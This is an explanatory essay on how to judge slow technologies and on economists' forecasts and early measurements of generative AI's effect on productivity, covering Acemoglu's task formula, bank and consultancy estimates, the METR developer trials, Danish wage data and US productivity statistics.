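Electricity took forty years to transform factories, which shows that a successful technology can be slow. Defenders of disappointing technologies often cite this example. But historians study electricity because it succeeded, so its history doesn't tell investors how often slow technologies succeed, which is what they need to know.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 promising technologies eventually succeed, and that all 10 are slow. Of the 90 that fail, 60 also linger for decades before people give up on them. Only 10 of the 70 slow technologies, or 14%, therefore succeed. Knowing that a technology is slow raises its estimated chance of success only from 10% to 14%, even though every success was slow. The belief that every collapse in expectations leads to a recovery similarly overlooks the technologies that failed.

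An early sign of success is useful only if failures rarely show it. If 8 of the 10 slow successes had falling costs in their early years, but only 12 of the 60 slow failures did, a slow technology with falling costs would have a 40% chance of success.

### Early signs of success

Falling cost is the easiest sign to measure. A 2019 article on hype in Issues in Science and Technology advised decision-makers to ask whether a technology's costs and performance were improving, and what would improve them further. The article doubted solar and wind power, but noted that batteries were rapidly getting cheaper. Its question about costs and performance was a better guide than its list of overhyped technologies. Reactor costs were rising in most countries by the 1970s, and investors could see this long before nuclear power's share of electricity peaked.

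A second sign is a first use in which the technology is clearly better than the alternatives. Mind Matters points out that steam engines began by pumping water out of coal mines, and that the first integrated circuits went into missiles. Newcomen's engine burned a great deal of coal, but that hardly mattered at a coal mine, so the engine was worth running for decades while engineers improved it. ASX's blockchain system had no such first use, because it had to match a working system at full scale on its first day.

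A successful first use does not guarantee that a technology will bring wider benefits. Nuclear reactors worked well in submarines, which could stay underwater for months because a reactor needs no air. Navies would pay very high prices for that, so the submarine reactor's success was little evidence that a utility could afford one.

The third sign is that people keep using a technology when nobody pays them to, which shows that it is worth its price and trouble to them. TradeLens had impressive users, but they did not bring in enough revenue to keep it going. Waymo's passengers pay for their rides, but its investors have been covering its losses, so it is not yet clear that a driverless taxi can cover its costs.

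Solar power would have failed this last test for years, since governments in Germany and elsewhere subsidised most of the panels people bought in the 2000s. But its costs were falling quickly during those years, and it already worked well on satellites and in remote places without a grid, so someone who required all three signs would have overlooked solar power.

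## Forecasts of what generative AI will add to productivity

Falling costs and paying users can suggest that a technology will succeed, but not how much it will add to growth. Since 2023 economists have tried to estimate this for generative AI. Some expect it to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while one model produces economic growth of 30% a year. Many of the forecasts use the same short formula, so readers can see which inputs cause the differences and try other values.

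### The task formula

The method divides the economy's work into tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain is roughly

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula weights the cost saving on each task by that task's share of GDP. It is a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If AI affects tasks that make up 10% of GDP and cuts their cost by 20%, total factor productivity rises by 2%. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Once firms have made the saving, growth returns to its old rate, as it did with the light bulb.

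### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the formula to the United States over ten years, using four inputs:

1. **Exposed tasks: 20%.** Other researchers had asked the AI model GPT-4 how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI could do. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if the answer was more than half, and weighted occupations by their wages.
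2. **Exposed tasks worth automating: 23%.** This came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It means that AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. **Labour cost saving: 27%.** This is the average from two experiments, in which AI saved 40% of the time on writing tasks and made customer service workers 14% faster.
4. **Labour's share of the cost: 0.535.** The total cost saving is therefore 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.

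Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. This is the share of the economy's tasks affected (4.6%) multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4%). The often-quoted figure of 0.71% comes from the April 2024 working paper, which used a labour share of 0.57.

Acemoglu considered even 0.66% an upper bound, because the experiments had tested tasks that AI learns easily, which have clear measures of success. He classed about 27% of exposed tasks as harder, such as diagnosing a patient, and guessed that AI would save only 7% of their labour cost. That cut the estimated gain to 0.53%.

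The weakest input to Acemoglu's forecast is the assumption that 23% of the work exposed to AI would be worth automating. Acemoglu took this figure from a study of image software and applied it to every kind of AI, and it assumed that computing would never get cheaper. In the same study, the share rose to about 50% after ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halved each year. Acemoglu replied that cheaper chips cut only part of the cost, since firms also pay for programmers and data.

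Acemoglu also lists four ways in which AI can raise productivity but estimates the gains from only two, automating tasks and helping people with the rest of their work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of his working paper, discusses all four. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. That judgement looks much weaker now that AI produces new results in mathematics.

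Acemoglu had no AI product to sell, and the Hewlett Foundation, a charity, funded the work. But a low forecast supports his earlier view that much recent automation was "so-so", with only small gains in productivity.

### Changing the inputs

Two months after Acemoglu's working paper, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the formula and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much. This table starts from Acemoglu's published inputs and changes them one at a time:

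| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years after this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.33% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.42% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 6.84% |

The largest change is also the most doubtful. The 60% came from a study that rated the abilities people use at work, not the tasks they do, and Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that it does not give a share of GDP. AI can help with an ability without being able to do most of the tasks that need it, so 60% is probably too high for this formula. The change from 23% to 50% is easier to defend, because it only assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper. The 40% saving is based partly on an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had excluded that experiment because it tested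 a single, well-defined program of a kind the tool had seen often.

Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by taking the lowest and then the highest value of every input. They also used history to estimate that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital boom in the United States, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. Both figures assume that AI will do as well as a technology that succeeded. Aghion had co-chaired a French government commission on AI, whose estimate was similar. In the newspaper column *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel called the 0.68 estimate a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel had also warned in their original note that the estimate could be too high if competition among AI suppliers is weak.

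### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey in 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of work tasks. Acemoglu's estimate was similar, at a fifth, so the share of tasks exposed to AI explains little of the gap between the two forecasts.

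Goldman Sachs's economists assumed widespread adoption, so they had no equivalent of Acemoglu's estimate that only 23% of the tasks exposed to AI would be profitable to automate within ten years. They expected 7% of workers to lose their jobs to AI and mostly find slightly less productive ones. Another 63% would keep their jobs, and their productivity growth would rise by as much as studies had found in firms using earlier kinds of AI, typically 2 to 3 points a year. Without any job losses, the forecast gain in national productivity growth was still 1.2 points a year, compared with about 1.5 in the main forecast, so most of it depends on those studies. Firms that adopt a technology early often have the most to gain from it, so their results may not apply to everyone else.

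The task formula can produce a similar result, but only with a much larger labour saving. Labour productivity usually rises about one and a half times as much as total factor productivity (TFP), because firms also invest more. A rise of 1.5 points a year therefore needs about 1 point of TFP growth, or 10% over a decade. If AI affects a quarter of tasks and labour makes up 0.535 of their cost, it has to save 75% of the labour in those tasks, since 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.535 ≈ 10%. The experiments Acemoglu used found savings of 14% to 40%.

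Hatzius and colleagues also estimated how the gain would vary with AI's capability, from 0.3 points a year if it could only skim a short article for the main point to 2.9 points if it could analyse the cost of medical care at every American hospital. Today's models can do much of the harder work, which favours the upper end of the range, but the forecast also depends on firms adopting them. The report's disclosures note that Goldman pays its analysts partly out of profits that include investment banking, and banks earn fees when technology companies raise money. Still, Goldman considered the estimate too uncertain to include in its main economic forecasts.

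McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, from June 2023, forecast a much lower 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year until 2040. The figure depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and whether workers use the time they save for other work. The low end is close to Acemoglu's forecast. McKinsey's estimates in trillions of dollars attracted more attention. The firm earns fees from advising companies on AI.

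When economists made these forecasts, the best models could draft a letter or a short program but rarely finish a long job alone. The experiments behind the forecasts mostly used GPT-3.5 and similar systems. Estimates of what AI can do and what it costs have therefore become outdated much faster than estimates of how quickly firms will adopt it.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts published since March 2023. Economists at the International Monetary Fund expected AI to add about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected 0.15 points a year in the United States until 2035.

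These forecasts are not independent of Acemoglu's, though they seem to confirm it. Both use his 23%, so all three rely on one study of image software. High forecasts also draw on earlier ones. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements calculated what would happen if AI added 1.5 points a year, a figure they took partly from Goldman Sachs. Cunningham's list includes the result as a separate forecast.

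*Miracle or Myth?*, by three OECD economists, refined the formula by adding the benefit that an industry gets when its suppliers become cheaper. It also allowed for a drag on growth, because people spend a smaller share of their income on things that become cheap and a larger share on services such as care, where AI helps less. The December 2024 version estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and a later version gives 0.3 to 0.9.

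The AI company Anthropic used the same framework with data on how people use its model, Claude. adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, reports its estimate as 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Part of the gap with Acemoglu's estimate comes from a difference in definition, since Anthropic's figure is for labour productivity. Anthropic's researchers also had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without help, and people mostly bring Claude the tasks it is good at. The company benefits from a high figure, but it also has data that academics lack.

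Forecasters with a commercial interest in AI do not always predict large gains. EY-Parthenon, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, expects a productivity gain of only 1.5% to 3% over the next decade, or 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points a year, according to the World Economic Forum (2026).

### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents to forecast the economy in each case.

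Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but their median forecast for GDP growth was only 2.5% a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49. That is slightly above the recent rate and above eight of nine official and private forecasts for the late 2020s. They expected TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. They most often attributed the small effect to slow adoption, and many cited electricity and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

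In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expected GDP growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Individual answers varied widely. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI would become, as Cunningham had argued.

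The scenarios are already becoming outdated. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Models now often finish software tasks of that length, so the programming part of that scenario looks close to what AI can do in 2026.

Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the economists were among the well-known ones the researchers had hoped to recruit. Reweighting the answers to match the people invited made little difference. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term geopolitical questions, which is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the economy of 2050. Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the survey.

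AI researchers expect more from the technology itself. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median answer was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. But those researchers have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or law firms change.

### When AI speeds up research

The task formula treats research like any other work. If research makes up 3% of the economy and AI halves its cost, the formula gives a one-time gain of 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5%. But if the economy keeps spending the same amount on research, it gets twice as much every year, and the discoveries accumulate. If this raised TFP growth from 1% to 2% a year, TFP would be 10% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 22% higher after twenty.

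Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI is an invention of a method of invention, as the microscope was. They think it is too early to know how much it will raise productivity.

The formula has another problem if AI speeds up research on AI. Better AI raises the share of tasks exposed to it, the share worth automating and the saving on each task, so a forecast that fixes these inputs at the start will become less accurate every year.

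Models that allow for this kind of feedback or for full automation give far higher estimates. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated that growth would reach about 18% a year if AI could do all work within twenty years. In GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI, revenue from AI pays for more chips and better AI, and growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect this so soon. The model also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly sixty times the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that year. In April 2025 Erdil and two other creators of GATE founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

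Doubling research may not double growth. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity growth had not risen, because new ideas had become harder to find. To raise growth, AI would have to increase research effort faster than ideas become harder to find.

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, built a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research. Growth speeds up, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. They assume that tasks are weak links, meaning that abundant work of one kind cannot replace scarce work of another. The tasks that machines have not taken over therefore limit total output, as in Amdahl's law. The 30% and the 4% depend largely on how easily abundant AI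 work can substitute for whatever remains scarce, which nobody has measured for AI this capable.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet as an important but normal technology, and they reject the view of AI as a superintelligence that will soon act beyond human control.

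In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention. Turning it into a product, such as a tool for editing code, is innovation. In diffusion, people adopt the product and then adapt their work to it, which happens as fast as organisations, habits and laws change. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan also stresses the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. If an agent handles 95% of invoices correctly and nobody can tell which 5% are wrong, a person still has to check them all.

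Stronger models alone do not refute this argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that many readers had come round to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, because the view does not depend on AI progress slowing down. A large effect on ordinary firms within a few years, without the slow reorganisation that factories needed, would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning the essay into a book, so they have a reason to defend it.

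Their argument is strong for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules change slowly. It is weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. AI could therefore speed up its own improvement without speeding up its adoption, so it might improve very quickly while most of the economy changes slowly. The trading firm Citadel Securities made this distinction in a note quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026).

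In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Acemoglu and Narayanan were senior advisers to the report.

### Which forecasts can already be checked

Forecasts of spending have turned out too low. Five American companies alone spent twice the worldwide figure in Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025*, although not all of their spending went on AI. In March 2023 Hatzius and colleagues suggested that American investment in AI could approach 1% of GDP by 2030. Furman estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 spending on data centres and their equipment was already 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend.

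Nobody can yet test Goldman Sachs' forecast that generative AI will add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth over ten years, because that period begins only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. According to the Census Bureau, a quarter of American businesses were using any kind of AI in late 2026. A year after the forecast, its co-author Joseph Briggs said in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that a larger effect on productivity would require wider use at work.

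Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* predicts a measurable effect from that year and a 0.4-percentage-point boost to growth by 2034. A fair test of the forecast will have to exclude growth from building data centres.

The effect Acemoglu forecasts is too small to detect in national statistics. When Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf corrected American productivity growth after 2004 for measurement errors, the estimate changed by 0.18 percentage points a year, more than twice the effect he predicts. His inputs are easier to check. He assumes that after ten years AI will affect 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the labour on them, or 1.2% of all labour. According to the World Economic Forum, survey research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis suggests that generative AI already saves workers about 1.6% of all working hours. People may misjudge the time they save, or spend it on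 something other than extra output. But if the survey is even roughly right, the time savings he assumed for a decade arrived in about three years.

Some forecasts can be checked at the end of the decade. Erik Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, a dispute discussed in geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson could win even if AI isn't the cause, because the pandemic at the start of the period also changed how people work. The GDP forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29 can be scored at about the same time.

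## What generative AI has added so far

It is too early to settle the bets about the late 2020s, but researchers have measured generative AI's effects on tasks, workers, firms and industries. They often find large gains on single tasks, small ones over a worker's whole week, and no visible gain in most companies' results. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the dozen years before, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed.

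### Single tasks

The best-known workplace study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, which predates ChatGPT, had been trained on the chats of the company's best agents and suggested replies during each chat. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, give the average productivity gain as 15% and the gain for novices as about 36%, while the most experienced staff hardly improved. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

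Other early experiments also found large savings, including a 40% saving on writing tasks that Acemoglu used in his forecast. Gains were smaller when people did their normal jobs. Programmers finished one well-defined exercise 56% faster with an AI tool, but *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments in which developers' output rose by 26% on average. Developers who had recently joined their company gained the most.

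AI can also make people's work worse. Researchers gave management consultants a problem chosen to be beyond the abilities of GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. Newer models can do much more, but users still have to recognise the problems a model gets wrong.

The size of a gain also depends on what researchers measure. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which customer service agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got higher ratings. But customers were about as likely as before to come back for more help. Alibaba gained from the extra speed, but the better ratings did not mean agents were solving more problems.

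Nearly all of these experiments tested tools that suggest text or answer questions. Few tested agents, which can carry out a whole job by themselves.

### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who had each contributed to a large open-source project for about five years. The programmers listed 246 real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and the jobs took two hours on average. For each job, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

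The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

The slowdown is a narrow result. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The programmers already knew their projects very well, the projects had high standards, and only 44% had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well help in other settings. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more widely, because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking people how much time it saves them.

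METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI than without it, and the new recruits 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

Both figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the rest. The true saving is 28%, but if the programmer submits only the seven, the measured saving is 10%.

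METR thinks that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Good evidence will become even harder to collect as the tools improve, because a randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without them. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some programmers regardless of their views on AI.

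### From faster programmers to finished software

A programmer's extra code is useful only after colleagues have checked it and customers have received it. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools have raised the number of code changes far more than the number of releases. Data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking programmers' work, may explain part of the difference. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports the company's figures for 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more than before, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and failures per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

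Faros sells its software to companies that worry about such problems, so its customers may not be typical. Its data also can't show what would have happened without AI. But the data fit Brooks's argument that writing code is only part of making software, and they suggest that AI has left the rest of the work undone and made it harder. A trial that measures how long one programmer takes to finish a task will include some of this extra work only if that programmer has to fix the mistakes before finishing.

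### How much work AI reaches

Estimates of how many people and companies use AI vary widely. The first three figures in this table come from a Federal Reserve comparison of three American surveys, as described by TechInformed. The others come from a survey of working-age adults, as reported in *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

| Measure | Share | When |
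|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% | End of 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Labour force working at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | Around the end of 2025 |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Working hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Working hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

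Counting firms gives a low figure for AI adoption partly because most firms are small. If one firm with 900 workers adopts AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers work at one that does. The surveys also ask different questions. A manager may not know that staff use a chatbot, and an executive may count a small pilot project as adoption.

The experiments and the wider results differ mostly because people use generative AI for a small share of their working hours. Out of every 100 hours that Americans work, they use it in 6.3 and believe that it saves them 2.2. Without it, the same work would have taken 8.5 hours, so the saving is about 26%, similar to the savings in experiments. Across all working hours, the saving is only about 2%.

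The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI. But the share of workers using it reaches half in only 40% of occupations, and for fewer than 3% of individual job tasks.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of work hours saved by generative AI has risen from 1.4% in late 2024 to 2.2%. The same team earlier estimated that a 1.6% saving had raised labour productivity by 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. If that ratio still holds, a 2.2% saving implies a productivity gain of about 1.8%, or half a percentage point a year since late 2022. This annual gain is several times Acemoglu's forecast and about a third of Goldman Sachs's.

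Half a point a year would be an important contribution, but the estimate depends on people's own judgement of how much time they saved. The programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The estimate also assumes that people used the saved time to produce something.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish records allow a test that does not depend on workers' impressions. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed for chatbot users and similar non-users.

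They found no difference in earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Daily users and people who reported large time savings earned no more than others. Employers that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired and dismissed people at similar rates to other employers.

The result is weaker evidence about productivity than about who benefits from it. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether firms with chatbots produced more. A worker who gets more done does not always earn more, and the extra value may go to the employer or the customer. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated average time savings of 3%. The study would have detected a matching 3% rise in pay, but would probably have missed a rise of 1%.

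Work was changing even though pay was not. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. In those workplaces, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. This suggests that training and clear permission matter, although employers who promote chatbots may also attract staff who are keen to use them. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time saved on other work, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote.

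Some users also moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. These users were too few to raise the average.

Humlum and Vestergaard also tested the common claim that AI is reducing employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had found that employment of early-career workers had fallen sharply in American occupations exposed to AI. The same pattern appeared in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for it, so something else was apparently reducing demand for these workers, at least until the end of 2024.

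### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The paper's first version gave the share reporting no effect as over 80%.

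Executives used AI themselves for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so they may not have been well placed to judge it. They expected it to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a point a year. A gain that small would also be hard to notice in a company whose sales change by several per cent a year for other reasons.

Companies have been more positive in public. A Financial Times analysis, cited by Fortune, found that 374 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, mentioned AI on calls with investors in the year to September 2025. Most of them described its effects as entirely positive. Executives have more reason to impress investors than survey researchers.

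A survey of 734 American finance executives gives a higher estimate. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *AI, productivity, and work*, asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, then calculated the effect on revenue per worker. The effect was about 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts for 2026 implied 1.8%. When asked directly about productivity, the executives gave larger figures than their answers on revenue and staff implied.

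This does not necessarily contradict the survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect. If one firm in ten gained 6% and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.6%.

The gains the finance executives described came mainly from better products and reaching more customers, and less from cutting costs. Some of the 0.6% may cancel out across the economy, because a company can raise its revenue by taking customers from a rival, as with targeted advertising. The figure may also leave out some gains, since a better product sold at the old price does not raise revenue until more people buy it.

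McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had not grown. AI can bring benefits without raising profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5% and competition forces them all to cut prices to match, profits stay the same and customers receive the whole gain. The benefit could therefore be growing even though the share is flat, but companies have less reason to spend more on AI if it doesn't raise their profits.

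### A few industries

Output per worker in America's information sector, which includes software publishers, telecoms companies and data centres, grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in information sector?* (2026) gives these figures and says they may be an early sign of gains from AI. But the sector's growth has long been unusually fast, averaging 7.68% a year since 2010, and the sector employs only 1.8% of workers.

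Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports a wider comparison by Eric Basmajian, the founder of EPB Research. He found that in the three industries that use AI most (information, finance and professional services), taken together, output per worker had grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2% from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

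Basmajian concluded that the gains had reached only about 15% of jobs, but his figures show a somewhat broader pickup. The three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their acceleration added roughly 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 percentage points to overall growth. The rest of the economy is three times as large and sped up by half a point, so it added about 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. Over a third of the pickup therefore came from industries that use AI less. Either AI is helping them too, or something else is raising productivity and has probably helped the heavy users as well.

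There are several possible explanations for that other cause. Between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, the information sector's output rose by 35% while its employment fell by 10%. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and started to cut jobs as interest rates rose. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times dates the upturn in American productivity to 2022, well before AI agents, and found hardly any rise in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. This counts against AI as the cause, because people there use it too. Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish workers' use of generative AI as comparable to Americans'.

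Unlike most European technology companies, American ones sell AI as well as using it. A data centre produces a lot of output with very few staff, so building more of them raises the information sector's output per worker even if no programmer works any faster. Gordon made a similar argument about computer makers in 1999. Later evidence mostly contradicted him, but comparable evidence does not yet exist for AI.

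The apparent effect on jobs is small and hard to attribute to AI. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2026 that employment in the American industries most exposed to AI was about 10,000 below its long-run trend over three months. Hiring for AI-related construction roughly offset this. Other Goldman economists found weaker employment growth in industries that rely more on AI, but this correlation doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

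### The dispute over the national figures

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The bureau first estimated 3.6%, then raised the figure after other statisticians revised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026).

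Annual rates show how much output per hour would grow if a quarter's growth continued for a year. Over those three months, it rose by about 1.2%, compared with the 0.9% first reported. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is more than four times what Acemoglu expects AI to add in a year, so a single quarter's growth is probably too noisy to be evidence about AI.

Productivity rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Recent growth is therefore clearly faster than in the 2010s but close to the long-run average, and it hardly sped up in the past year, while AI use was growing fast. In manufacturing, output per hour was slightly lower than a year earlier.

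Brynjolfsson is the best-known economist who already sees AI's effect in these figures. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Output had kept growing while statisticians had sharply cut their estimates of job growth. He took this as a sign that the economy was leaving the dip of the J-curve.

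He is also well placed to win his bet with Gordon. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year for nearly seven years, so about 0.8% a year until the end of 2029 would be enough. But nearly three of those years had passed before ChatGPT existed.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve read the same data differently. They conclude that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect appears small so far. They still expect its effects on productivity to be large and long-lasting. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) pointed out that financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs showed "limited signs of broad-based transformation".

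Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, goes further, writing that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). He cites flat profit margins and revenue per worker in the S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. The margins are weak evidence, for the same reason that McKinsey's profit figure is. Flat revenue per worker is better evidence against a large gain, but changes in prices and demand would easily hide the 0.6% gain that the finance executives estimated for 2025.

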